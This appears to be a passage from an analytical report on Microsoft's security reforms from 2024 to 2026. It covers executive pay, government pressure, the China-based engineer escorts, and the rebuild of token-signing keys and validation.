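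The reduction Nadella requested in 2024 was more than three times the most that the new category could take from him. The directors can still use their discretion to cut his pay after another serious breach, and the precedent makes it harder for them to do nothing. But the 2024 cut depended on Nadella asking for it. The formula gives him only a small financial reason to choose security over sales, so the pay change is not strong evidence that Microsoft's priorities have shifted. Its main value is probably that the directors must now discuss and score security every year.

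### Staff reviews and deputy security chiefs

Microsoft also considers security when setting ordinary employees' pay. Each performance review includes a Security Core Priority, under which employees describe how they contributed to security. For example, a developer might discuss flaws they fixed, and an administrator might discuss old accounts they removed.

This requirement applies to people in the kinds of jobs where the mistakes behind the two breaches were made, such as mail developers and the administrators of test accounts. An engineer's review can also affect promotion, which may matter more than a small change in one year's bonus. The requirement's effect depends on how managers weigh security against other work. If a developer who delays a feature to fix a security flaw gets a worse review than a colleague who releases on time, the Security Core Priority will make little difference.

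Azure will be an important test because, by Nate Warfield's account, new features used to win promotions there. In November 2026 Azure's head, Arun Ulagaratchagan, announced larger stock awards for the strongest performers and formal discussions with employees who fall short, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. He told staff that competition in AI had never been more intense. These changes could strengthen the incentive to do security work if managers count it as exceptional performance, or weaken it if they mostly reward speed.

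Microsoft has also made security training mandatory and appointed deputy chief information security officers for its main divisions. The training can teach staff to recognize a risk, but completion rates measure only how many people took the course. The deputies have authority over their divisions and contribute to a company-wide register of security risks. If the team responsible for the aging consumer key had reported it in such a register in 2021, someone senior enough to demand its replacement could have learned of it.

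### Hayete Gallot replaces Charlie Bell

On February 4, 2026, Nadella told employees in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Hayete Gallot would replace Bell as executive vice president for security. Gallot came from Google, where she was president of customer experience for its cloud business. Before that, she spent more than 15 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales, working on Windows and Office and later leading sales strategy for its business products.

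Bell moved to a new job in engineering quality and continued to report to Nadella. Nadella said they had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to work as an engineer again instead of running a large organization. Nadella also appointed Ales Holecek, who had spent years designing some of Microsoft's main platforms, as chief architect for security under Gallot.

Nadella thanked Bell for rallying the company behind the Secure Future Initiative but did not say who would lead the program next. He wrote more about the security business, citing progress with Security Copilot, a set of AI tools for security teams, growing use of the data-protection product Purview, and an increase in customers. Gallot's team would be accountable for the pace of work on security products.

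### Job cuts and the buyout offer

Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs in July 2026, 2.1% of its workforce, after eliminating more than 15,000 the year before (Expansión, *Microsoft ofrece retiros a 60,000 trabajadores tras acumular miles de despidos*, 2026). The company said it wanted to concentrate staff and investment on its strategic priorities. New hiring offset some of the losses, and total employment fell from 228,000 to 223,000 in the year to June 2026. From April to June 2026, Microsoft spent about $41 billion on capital investment, mainly data centers and other computing infrastructure.

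These company-wide totals do not show how many of those who left worked on security. Later, in October, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada and India. Staff in security, marketing and the commercial business were not eligible, according to a Reuters report cited by Rediff. Microsoft evidently did not want to encourage its security specialists to leave.

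But the exemption does not protect all of the program's work, because product teams do much of it. The offer included employees in the Windows and devices division and those working on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Some of them may have been responsible for making those products safer, even though they were outside the security organization.

### Whether selling security now comes first

Nine days after Nadella's announcement, the security analyst Uren (2026) argued in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. He thought the company had taken security seriously only when the government forced it to. Bell arrived from Amazon in 2021, and a profile in The Information the following year described long-serving managers resisting his proposals for a faster response to vulnerabilities. In Uren's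 view, Bell could accomplish much more after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report in April 2024, but the government pressure disappeared when the Trump administration disbanded the board.

Uren found further evidence in how Nadella introduced Gallot. Nadella emphasized her commercial experience and the growth of the security business, and Uren saw nothing in the announcement about the importance of actual security.

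That last criticism goes too far. Nadella called security one of the company's core priorities and described Gallot's assignment as "mission critical work". Uren also left out the appointment of Holecek, an engineer, as chief architect. The commercial side of the job was not new, since Bell had built the organization that makes Microsoft's security products and run it alongside the reform program. Still, Nadella's emphasis had changed. His February 2026 announcement did not repeat his May 2024 instruction to employees about what to do when security conflicted with another goal, though an announcement about a new executive is a less natural place for it.

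Uren's account of government pressure fits the timing of the program's expansion and the new bonus formula. But the changes did not need continued pressure to last. After the government dismissed the review board's members, the directors still scored Nadella on security for fiscal 2025, and more than a year later Microsoft kept its security staff out of the buyout offer.

Microsoft's leaders told Geller that the effort to change the company's security culture was producing results (*Accountability, oversight and AI*, 2026). They know far more than Uren about what happens inside Microsoft, but they have a strong interest in saying that the effort is working.

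Since Gallot's appointment, Nadella has continued to promote security products, especially for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In October 2026 he said that Agent 365, which manages and secures agents, covered more than 50 million of them, 30% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Customers need such tools because an agent with excessive permissions poses much the same danger as the OAuth application that Midnight Blizzard took over.

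Selling security products can help Microsoft protect itself if it uses the same tools on its own systems. Sales and security conflict when the same engineers could either build something customers will pay for or repair something customers already assume is safe. Uren shows that Nadella was talking more about sales, but he offers no evidence that Microsoft had moved engineers or money away from repairs. His warning is reasonable given the company's history, but a change in tone does not establish that Microsoft has abandoned its reforms.

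## Pressure from Congress and federal agencies, 2024 to 2026

If Uren is right that Microsoft put security first only when the government forced it to, we would expect Microsoft to have done more on security when the pressure rose and less when it fell. Between 2024 and 2026 the government applied pressure unevenly. Congress questioned Microsoft in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated its licensing, and the Pentagon banned one of its practices. But the government also dismissed the members of the review board that had criticized Microsoft most harshly, and kept buying the company's software.

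### The House hearing of June 2024

Brad Smith was the only witness at the House Committee on Homeland Security's June 13, 2024, hearing on the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. He said Microsoft accepted every finding. Of the board's 25 recommendations, 16 applied to Microsoft, and Smith said the company had added all 16 to the Secure Future Initiative, along with 18 other measures, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript.

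Smith conceded less when members asked about particular failings. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the State Department, rather than Microsoft, had found the intrusion. Smith replied that this was how things should work, because nobody can see everything. Thompson said the government paid Microsoft to find intruders. Smith's point is true in general, but only Microsoft held the records of issued tokens that later exposed the forgeries.

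Clay Higgins asked why Microsoft had taken six months to correct its crash-dump post. Smith said his staff had told him the company's theory had changed, but not in a way that gave customers anything to act on. Higgins did not accept that answer as "thoroughly honest". Smith later told another member that Microsoft should have updated the post again.

Several members asked about China. Smith said it provided about 1.4% or 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and that the company had offered 700 or 800 employees there the chance to move abroad. Carlos Gimenez raised a 2017 Chinese law that requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. Smith said Microsoft did not comply with the law and that China did not always enforce it. He said he personally refused improper requests and that employees in China had no authority to grant them. Gimenez answered that China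 would arrest those employees, not sue them. Denying employees that authority might block an official demand, but an engineer under threat could still secretly misuse technical access. Smith did not mention that engineers in China were helping to maintain Pentagon systems, a fact that became public 13 months later.

Smith announced that Microsoft's directors had voted the day before to tie a third of the individual part of senior executives' bonuses to security. Seth Magaziner asked how much of their total pay this would affect, noting that security would count for only about 3% if the individual part was a tenth of the total. Smith guessed that the individual part was 15% or 20% of cash pay, and much less with stock included. Under the formula Microsoft adopted, security made up less than 2% of Smith's own target pay.

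At the end, Thompson asked for a series of commitments. Smith agreed that Microsoft would be open with customers about vulnerabilities and the causes of breaches, and would keep evaluating the risks of doing business in hostile countries. He had also invited CISA to send a team to Microsoft's headquarters to examine every detail of the program. Such a review could partly make up for the lack of public deadlines.

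### Senator Wyden and an old encryption method

Senator Ron Wyden had been pressing agencies to act since July 2023, when he asked the FTC, CISA and the Justice Department to hold Microsoft responsible for the Storm-0558 breach. He also asked for the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation, and that request did more than any of his others to change Microsoft's behavior.

On September 10, 2025, Wyden (2025) asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence" over a weak default setting in Windows. His main example was Ascension, a large nonprofit hospital system. In February 2024, a contractor using an Ascension laptop clicked a malicious link in Microsoft's Bing and installed malware. Hackers moved from the laptop to the server that managed the organization's accounts, spread ransomware to thousands of computers, and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

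They gained control of that server with a technique called Kerberoasting. On a Windows network, an ordinary user can request a ticket for a service such as a database. Windows encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the service. An intruder can copy the ticket and try passwords on their own computer until one decrypts it, without triggering any limit on failed sign-ins. RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, makes each guess fast. Windows also supported a much stronger method but still allowed RC4 by default.

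Wyden's staff asked Microsoft in July 2024 to warn customers in plain English. That October, the company published a highly technical post on a Friday afternoon and promised an update to disable RC4, a weak cipher. The update had not arrived 11 months later, when Wyden wrote to the FTC, though Microsoft has since moved to retire RC4 as a default.

Microsoft had a reason to move slowly, because turning off an old encryption method can lock out equipment that supports nothing else. That does not excuse the obscure warning, since customers could have protected themselves with passwords of at least 14 characters if they had known they needed to. Wyden compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services" because it also sells security products. The comparison is unfair, since criminals attacked the hospitals, but he identified a real conflict of interest.

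The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so Wyden's request fell within its powers. As of December 2026, the FTC had not announced a case against Microsoft over the defaults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating whether Microsoft competed fairly. Fortune (2024) reported in November 2024 that the agency had sent the company a demand for information running to hundreds of pages, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. The demand covered cloud computing, licensing, security products and AI, as well as security incidents in Microsoft's cloud, according to Fortune. ProPublica explained that the demand works like a subpoena, so Microsoft could not decline to answer it, although it could decline to answer the review board.

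The FTC's investigation continued after the change of administration in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the questions concerned licensing, and that competitors complained that Microsoft's terms and bundling made it hard for them to win customers. In February 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of those competitors, asking how Microsoft bundled AI, security and identity software with its other products, according to Sophia in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*. Kim (2026) noted in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* that new details emerged in June about whether Microsoft used licensing terms and AI features to lock in customers. Two years after the investigation began, the FTC had not publicly filed a complaint.

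Even a successful antitrust case might not make Microsoft's products safer. It could help indirectly by making it cheaper for customers to leave, which would give Microsoft a stronger reason to satisfy them. But bundling also gives security tools to customers who would never have bought them separately, and some of those customers could end up less protected if the FTC forced Microsoft to unbundle the tools.

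### The empty review board

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) reported that an internal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. According to Axios's *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a former member said any new members would probably have to start from scratch.

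There were reasonable arguments for changing the board. At the 2024 hearing, Smith said it was probably a mistake to include people who worked for the reviewed company's competitors. He warned that the next company might be less willing to share information than Microsoft had been. Magaziner pointed out that members who worked for Microsoft's competitors had recused themselves from the review. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the Homeland Security Committee, also worried about conflicts of interest and asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone restored it.

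A department official said in February 2025 that the Cyber Safety Review Board would return "at the right time". Four Democratic senators, including Wyden, called for its immediate return that May, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty in late November 2026. Microsoft's email service had just failed for most of a day, and the only detailed explanation came from the company. The old board might not have investigated that failure, since none of its three completed reviews covered an accidental outage.

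Congress has two proposals to replace the Cyber Safety Review Board. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power, which the old board lacked. On November 17 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican who had questioned Microsoft president Brad Smith in 2024, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. Both proposals are in committee and will expire if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

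CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term. By November 2026 it had added more than 200 people to critical jobs and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency had also lacked a permanent leader since January 2025. These losses made it harder for CISA to provide the continuing scrutiny that Smith had invited.

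### Engineers in China and their digital escorts

On July 15, 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems (Dudley, 2025, *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*). US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised the engineers' work. ProPublica had also published Andrew Harris's account.

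Microsoft had created the arrangement about a decade earlier to win federal cloud business. Since 2011, cloud companies selling to the government had needed to show that people working with federal data had the right background checks and authorization. The Pentagon also required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. With escorts, Microsoft could use its engineers worldwide without giving foreign engineers direct responsibility for the data.

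Many escorts had the required clearance but lacked the technical skill to tell whether an engineer's commands would repair a server or give a spy access. According to *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers* (Dudley, 2025), Microsoft said escorts were trained in protecting sensitive data and in the specific commands they used. Microsoft also had an internal process called Lockbox for checking whether requests were safe. These measures could catch careless mistakes and obvious abuse, but a skilled engineer could disguise a harmful change as routine maintenance. ProPublica's reports described a serious risk but no known case of espionage.

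Microsoft responded within three days, saying on July 18 that it had stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department cloud systems. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should never have access to the department's systems, ProPublica reported. He ordered a review of the practice.

Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, which serves public agencies other than the Pentagon. It said it was considering whether to stop using China-based engineers for those customers too. It declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace the China-based engineers on Pentagon systems.

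Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that Microsoft might also have misled the outside firms responsible for screening its security. Microsoft may have discussed the practice with some officials, but that would not be adequate disclosure, because officials change jobs and later reviewers depend on the written record.

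The Pentagon shares the blame for Microsoft's use of China-based personnel on defense systems, since ProPublica found that Pentagon officials had failed to notice the practice under three administrations. In late August 2025 the department warned Microsoft about a breach of trust, called for an outside audit and investigated the program. In September it banned technology vendors from using personnel based in China on its systems (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). Microsoft said it would follow the new rules. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

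### Why the government kept buying

The government would have found it difficult to threaten Microsoft with the loss of contracts if it missed security deadlines. Higgins told Smith there was "no plan B", and Thompson gave figures at the hearing that help explain the difficulty. Microsoft supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software, such as Word and Excel, and a reported 25% to 30% of its government revenue came from contracts awarded without competition.

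Smith countered that Microsoft received only about 3% of federal spending on information technology. Both figures can be accurate, because that budget covers far more than office software. But the 3% figure is a poor measure of dependence, since an agency may spend most of its money elsewhere and still be unable to work if its email and sign-in systems stop.

Replacing those systems would mean moving years of mail and documents, retraining staff, and reconnecting every program that relies on Microsoft accounts. Licensing can add to the cost, and the FTC has been examining whether Microsoft imposed punitive terms on customers who wanted to move their data to a competitor's cloud. An agency would also have to pay for two systems during the move, and mistakes could create new security gaps. Smith told the committee that attackers look for the seams between products from different suppliers,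 though he still favored using more than one supplier.

The government's approval process also favors existing suppliers. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a cloud provider documents its security controls, an assessor checks them, and agencies can reuse the resulting authorization. This spares agencies repeated work but makes an approved product much easier to buy than a new one. A threat to withdraw approval from a widely used product is hard to carry out because doing so would disrupt the work of many agencies. The escort affair also showed how much reviewers can miss when a company omits important information from its paperwork.

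Microsoft could probably survive losing federal business. Smith guessed that governments worldwide provided less than 10% of its revenue. Other customers might take a federal departure as a warning, but Smith said those he had recently met in Stockholm wanted Microsoft to fix its problems and did not want to switch.

Kirsten Davies, who became the Pentagon's chief information officer in December 2025, finalized another large commitment, a $9.7 billion agreement with Dell to consolidate Microsoft software and services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Buying centrally may get the department better prices, and the department could use the same bargaining power to demand better security, but an agreement this large also makes a threat to leave Microsoft less believable.

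### What the pressure achieved

Government pressure still produced results. Besides expanding the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft made several changes, some of them quickly:

- Its directors approved the new bonus rules the day before Smith testified, although they normally made such decisions in July or August.
- The company appointed a deputy security chief for newly acquired businesses after the board criticized how it had handled the Affirmed Networks laptop.
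- It made more security logs free, and Smith told the committee he wished it had done so sooner.
- It published its guidance on Kerberoasting less than 11 weeks after Wyden's staff asked for it.

Microsoft might have made some of these changes anyway, since customers were also angry and the Secure Future Initiative predated the board's report. The early vote on bonuses is the clearest sign that the hearing influenced Microsoft. ProPublica deserves much of the credit for the change in China, because the Pentagon acted only after ProPublica exposed the practice.

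Microsoft moved fastest when officials or journalists publicly identified a specific problem that it could fix without losing much revenue. It was slower to disable RC4, which risked breaking customers' systems, and it never published the full set of deadlines the review board had requested. This pattern partly supports Uren's argument about pressure, but it also suggests the government could have achieved more by making narrower demands and following up on them. The Pentagon's ban on China-based personnel is the firmest result because Microsoft must obey it to keep the department's business, whereas it could reverse its new bonus rules without any agency's approval.

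## The rebuild of signing keys and token checks, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, months before the review board's report and the House hearing, Microsoft promised to protect its signing keys better. By September 2024 it was creating and storing the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and by late 2025 it had moved most of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing. It has disclosed much less about measures that would limit the damage if someone stole a key.

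### What the review board asked for

In two of its recommendations to all cloud providers, the Cyber Safety Review Board described what a safer sign-in system would need. In Recommendation 5, it said providers should log every access to their identity systems and the private keys inside them, and analyze those logs continuously for signs of intruders. They should keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For some valuable logs, the board suggested ten years or more.

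Recommendation 6 asks providers to design their systems so that a single theft is much less likely to open everything. The board listed eight practices and allowed providers to use equivalents:

- Replace keys automatically and often, for example every month.
- Store keys in isolated systems, using HSMs where feasible.
- Record each token when issuing it, and check that record when someone presents the token.
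- Limit the scope of each key, in some cases to a single customer.
- Bind each token to a particular request or session, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.
- Use the same library to check tokens in every service.
- Add private data to genuine tokens, which can help expose forgeries.
- Link all the tokens that come from one sign-in, and show customers the link in their logs.

The board wrote that each practice would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 breach. The practices overlap, which is useful because such breaches rarely have a single cause. According to Biometric Update, the NIST draft on token theft attributes recent incidents to a combination of weaknesses, including poor key protection.

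### How Google, Amazon and Oracle did it

To keep token records, Google gives each credential a unique identifier and stores that identifier in a database. This method cannot protect outside services that only rely on a provider's sign-in system. Google also made tokens without such a record expire sooner.

At Amazon, each user or role has a unique secret key, which the customer's software uses to derive a narrowly scoped key for signing each request. An attacker would have to steal a separate secret for each user or role they wanted to impersonate. Oracle's customers also sign each request, using their separate key pairs.

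Microsoft could not simply have copied Amazon's or Oracle's designs for email, because they suit software that can hold a key and sign every request, which an ordinary browser opening a mailbox does not do. Google's email service is a closer comparison, but Google has not eliminated the risk of stolen tokens either. Google Cloud warns that its command-line tool keeps access tokens on the user's computer. These tokens last an hour by default and up to 12 hours under some settings.

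### Moving the keys into hardware

Microsoft already sold the technology it needed for the rebuild. In 2021, the year it stopped rotating its own consumer signing keys, it launched Managed HSM, a service that stores customers' keys in dedicated hardware. Microsoft says its own operators cannot access those keys.

Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) announced that Entra ID and MSA now used this service to create, store and replace the keys that sign access tokens, with no human involvement. The company had also moved its own AD FS signing keys into HSMs. Andrew Harris had warned about this kind of key, and Brad Smith had told senators in 2021 that customers could protect theirs in HSMs.

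Microsoft said it had created all current Entra ID and Microsoft account (MSA) keys for its public and US government clouds inside the new system instead of importing old ones. This mattered because a hardware security module (HSM) cannot protect a key that someone has already copied.

Automatic rotation would have retired the 2016 key long before Storm-0558 used it, and isolated storage would have made the key much harder to copy. Microsoft separately restricted access to crash dumps from its production systems, which would block the route in its abandoned explanation of the theft. But nobody can confirm that these changes close the route the thieves took, because Microsoft does not know how they got the key.

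Key rotation also leaves a thief some time to use a stolen key. Storm-0558's known campaign lasted about six weeks, so even with monthly rotation, a stolen key could have worked for much of it. The September 2024 report does not give Microsoft's rotation interval. A hardware security module (HSM) does not stop an intruder who controls the signing service from requesting signatures on forged tokens.

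### Protecting the key while it is in use

A busy sign-in system that uses a conventional hardware security module (HSM) has to trade speed against security, according to TechRadar's coverage of Microsoft's newer hardware. If the HSM makes every signature, each request has to cross the network and back, which slows signing. If the HSM releases the key to a nearby server, signing is faster but the key is more exposed.

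Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that it protected its signing keys with hardware security modules and virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates part of a computer's memory from the rest of the operating system. This suggests that the keys are sometimes held in the memory of ordinary servers, although the company did not say which machine makes each signature.

Confidential virtual machines reduce the risk of using keys in memory. Azure's chief technology officer presented the general design at a 2026 conference. As Russinovich (2026), in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, outlined it, the process has four steps:

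1. The software runs in a protected area that the host machine cannot read.
2. The protected area produces evidence of what it is running.
3. A separate service checks the evidence and issues a result.
4. The HSM releases secrets to the protected area only if that result satisfies a policy.

By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the MSA signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the Entra ID signing service. It had also added other defenses after its red team, employees who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, tested the new setup. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens. In his 2026 slides, Russinovich listed a token signing service called XKMS at 100%, but he did not identify the keys it uses, so it is unclear whether this includes the remaining Entra ID machines.

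Those last few machines could pose a disproportionate risk if they use the same keys as the others, because an intruder could concentrate on them.

With this design, a dishonest administrator who copied the host machine's memory would get only encrypted data. The design offers less protection against an intruder who exploits a bug in the signing software, because that software has legitimate access to the key. The evidence check can confirm that an approved program is running, but not that the program is free of flaws.

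Microsoft has also designed a chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, that sits inside the server, so it can sign quickly without releasing the key to the server's software. TechRadar reported that Microsoft planned to put it in all new data center servers. Microsoft describes its protection as FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the second-highest level of a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Microsoft says the chip can also form a secure link with a confidential virtual machine. It works alongside the central Managed HSM service, which still creates and manages keys.

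If the 2016 key had never left such a chip, a crash dump could not have contained it. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) emphasizes that the company has published the chip's firmware and drivers, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. Microsoft's public summaries of the program do not say whether Entra ID or MSA uses the chip to sign tokens.

### One library for checking tokens

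Exchange Online had accepted a consumer key for organizations' mail, a mistake that better key storage would not have corrected. Microsoft responded by having all its services check tokens with the same software. The board had found that Microsoft's use of various libraries made consistent token checks harder and slowed the repairs in 2023.

| Date | Share of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by the standard software |
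|---|---|
| September 2024 | More than 73% |
| April 2025 | 90% |
| November 2025 | More than 94% |

This is good progress and addresses a known cause of the breach. With the correct check, Storm-0558 could still have used the key to open consumer mailboxes, but not mailboxes at the State and Commerce Departments.

The percentages are based on tokens rather than services, so a busy service such as Exchange Online can raise them a great deal, while a forgotten interface with little traffic hardly affects them. An attacker may prefer the forgotten interface. In 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed an Entra ID flaw in which an old interface failed to check which tenant a token came from.

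The figures also exclude programs run by other companies, which have to update their own software. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had also begun measuring adoption for MSA and its internal identity systems, but its summary gave no percentage for them. Microsoft did not update the Entra ID figure when it announced its July 2026 report.

A gap in a shared library, like the one that misled the Exchange Online engineers in 2022, can affect every service at once. But engineers can fix it in one place, and Microsoft can test one library much more thoroughly than dozens.

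### Catching forgeries and limiting each key

By September 2024, Microsoft had begun adding private data to tokens and using logs from its standard library to look for tokens that lacked this data. The check could have exposed Storm-0558 before the State Department did, unless the group had noticed the extra data in the genuine tokens it had stolen in earlier campaigns. Only some services used the check at that point, and Microsoft planned to extend it to all services.

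Checking each token against a record gives stronger protection. Microsoft already had such records in 2023, but Exchange Online did not check them before opening a mailbox.

CISA considers tokens without such a check especially vulnerable, but it lists improving token validation among the complex challenges providers face. Checking a record adds work to every request, and users could lose access if the database fails.

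One of Microsoft's seven identity objectives is "stateful validation", which uses stored information about a token. Microsoft expects this to help detect forgeries. Its November 2025 summary reported "standardized validation" with "high coverage for critical tokens", but did not define a critical token, give a percentage, or make clear whether Microsoft looks up each token as Google does.

Microsoft has also been vague about how many customers each key covers. It aims to divide keys more finely so that a stolen key gives access to less. In November 2025 it reported that it had done this for "many key types" and limited the scope of sensitive keys. This could mean a separate key for each customer, each region or each kind of service. The difference matters because a key for one region might still cover millions of people.

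### Binding tokens to devices

The board recommended that providers adopt emerging standards for binding tokens to devices, including one in which a program proves that it holds a private key when it uses a token. Microsoft's seven identity objectives do not include binding tokens to devices. In September 2024 Microsoft marked the recommendation as in progress and gave no details.

Binding tokens to devices would have done little to stop the 2023 forgeries, because the hackers could have bound the forged tokens to their own devices. But it might have spared investigators their early search for stolen tokens.

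Token binding could have made more difference in 2021, when Storm-0558 used the Affirmed Networks engineer's token. With a bound token, the group would have had to keep working through the engineer's device, which would have been slower and perhaps easier to notice. If the group did find the signing key during that intrusion, binding might have helped prevent the theft.

### Keeping the evidence

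By September 2024 Microsoft had set a two-year retention period for the security logs of its identity systems, covering the life of its current signing keys, and had set up alerts that page staff about any interaction with the systems that hold those keys. These alerts could reveal a theft in progress, but they would not have helped if, as Microsoft suspects, Storm-0558 took a copy of a key that had already left the secure environment.

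Keeping logs for two years may be slightly too short. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021, and the State Department alerted Microsoft in mid-June 2023. If Microsoft had deleted each log entry after two years, it would have lost about the first two months of that intrusion by then. The board's rule would have preserved the relevant logs because the stolen key was still valid. The two rules differ much less for keys that Microsoft replaces often.

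Logging elsewhere in the company was less complete. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that just over 72% of its services fully followed its standard log format.

### Microsoft's progress against the board's list

The table compares Microsoft's latest public statements with the board's recommendations. The last column lists details missing from the September 2024 report and Microsoft's later summaries.

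| Practice | Provider the board gave as an example | Microsoft's reported progress | What Microsoft has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rotation | Google | In place for Entra ID and MSA | How often it replaces keys |
| Isolated key storage | None named | Keys in HSMs; MSA signing service and about 95% of Entra ID signing machines on confidential computing | Whether the HSM makes each signature or releases the key |
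| Shared library | None named | More than 94% of Entra ID tokens for its own applications | Which services remain outside; the share for MSA |
| Record of issued tokens | Google | "High coverage for critical tokens" | The percentage, and whether services look up each token |
| Narrow key scope | Amazon, Oracle | Done for "many key types" | How many customers the broadest key covers |
| Bound tokens | Amazon | In progress in September 2024 | Coverage or a completion date |
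| Private data in tokens | None named | In limited use in September 2024 | How many services now use it |
| Long-lasting logs | None named | Two years for identity systems | Whether the period starts when a key expires |

Microsoft has published the most about measures that make keys harder to steal or stop services from accepting the wrong key. It has published less about token records and key scope, which would matter most after a theft. Customers can reasonably conclude that repeating the 2023 breach in the same way would be much harder, but they cannot tell how much an attacker could access with a key stolen today.

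Microsoft could disclose the largest number of customers that any one key covers without revealing how to steal that key. It may have good reasons to withhold some other details, such as which services skip a check, because an attacker would want to know them.

Outsiders can also do little to check the figures, which all come from Microsoft. The board had suggested a remedy in its seventh recommendation, which called on CISA to ask major providers every year which of these practices they follow, publish the answers, and name any company that refused to respond. That would let customers compare providers on the same terms.

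### Preparing for quantum computers

HSMs and confidential virtual machines protect a private key from theft, but a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one, which anyone can download. Post-quantum cryptography addresses this by using mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

On June 30, 2026, Russinovich announced that Microsoft would move its critical products and services to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He said research advances could bring quantum computers able to break current cryptography sooner than expected, and cited US and French guidance to adopt post-quantum methods as early as 2030 in some high-risk systems. Microsoft's plan covers network traffic, stored data, and the chains of trust behind software, devices and services. The work on chains of trust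 includes keeping keys in hardware and making the signing process auditable.

Governments worry most about attackers who collect encrypted data now to read it later. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described this threat, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in its summary of a US executive order. Stolen mail can stay valuable for decades, so encrypted messages are already at risk. Sign-in tokens are at less immediate risk because they usually expire in little more than an hour. To forge one, an attacker would need a working quantum computer while Microsoft's services still accepted the signing key.

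Microsoft has reason to start moving to post-quantum signatures early, because every service that checks its current signatures, including programs run by other companies, must support the new kind before Microsoft can retire the old. In November 2025, its work on post-quantum identity systems was still limited to early planning and some pilots. By July 2026, Microsoft had made the change a measured requirement of the Secure Future Initiative and offered post-quantum encryption and signatures on its major platforms.

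The 2029 target is more specific than the May 2024 objectives, none of which had a completion date. But in its July announcement, Microsoft did not list the critical services the target covers or say whether they include the systems that sign Entra ID and MSA tokens.

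## The clean-up of tenants, staff accounts and networks, 2024 to 2026

Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft executives' mail by guessing a password in an old test tenant and using a test application with excessive permissions. Microsoft has since deleted millions of idle tenants and more than a million unused applications. It has also tried to stop intruders in one part of the company from reaching the rest.

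### How small gaps join into a path

Each gap on that route might have looked minor to the team responsible for it. A badly protected test tenant does little harm if nothing inside it has access elsewhere, and an application with excessive permissions is safe until somebody takes it over. In July 2026 Microsoft wrote that the most serious failures come from several weaknesses that an attacker can chain together, and rarely from one missing control.

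Large companies accumulate these weaknesses easily. *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) explained that mergers leave behind tenants that nobody manages, as do employees who set up services without telling the IT department. Dadzie was introducing a Microsoft product for finding such tenants, but Microsoft's own history supports the point.

Checking systems one at a time can miss an attack path that runs through several of them. Microsoft advises customers to map which parts of their environment trust which others, then look for places where an attacker could move from one to another. It has also built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, sign-in settings, network layout and running state together. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so few were false alarms, but that figure does not measure how many paths the system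 misses.

An attacker needs every link in the path, so breaking any one can stop the attack. The table shows what Microsoft said in its September 2024 report and in its summaries from April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The April 2025 device count comes from Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). Some definitions changed between reports, which limits comparisons over time.

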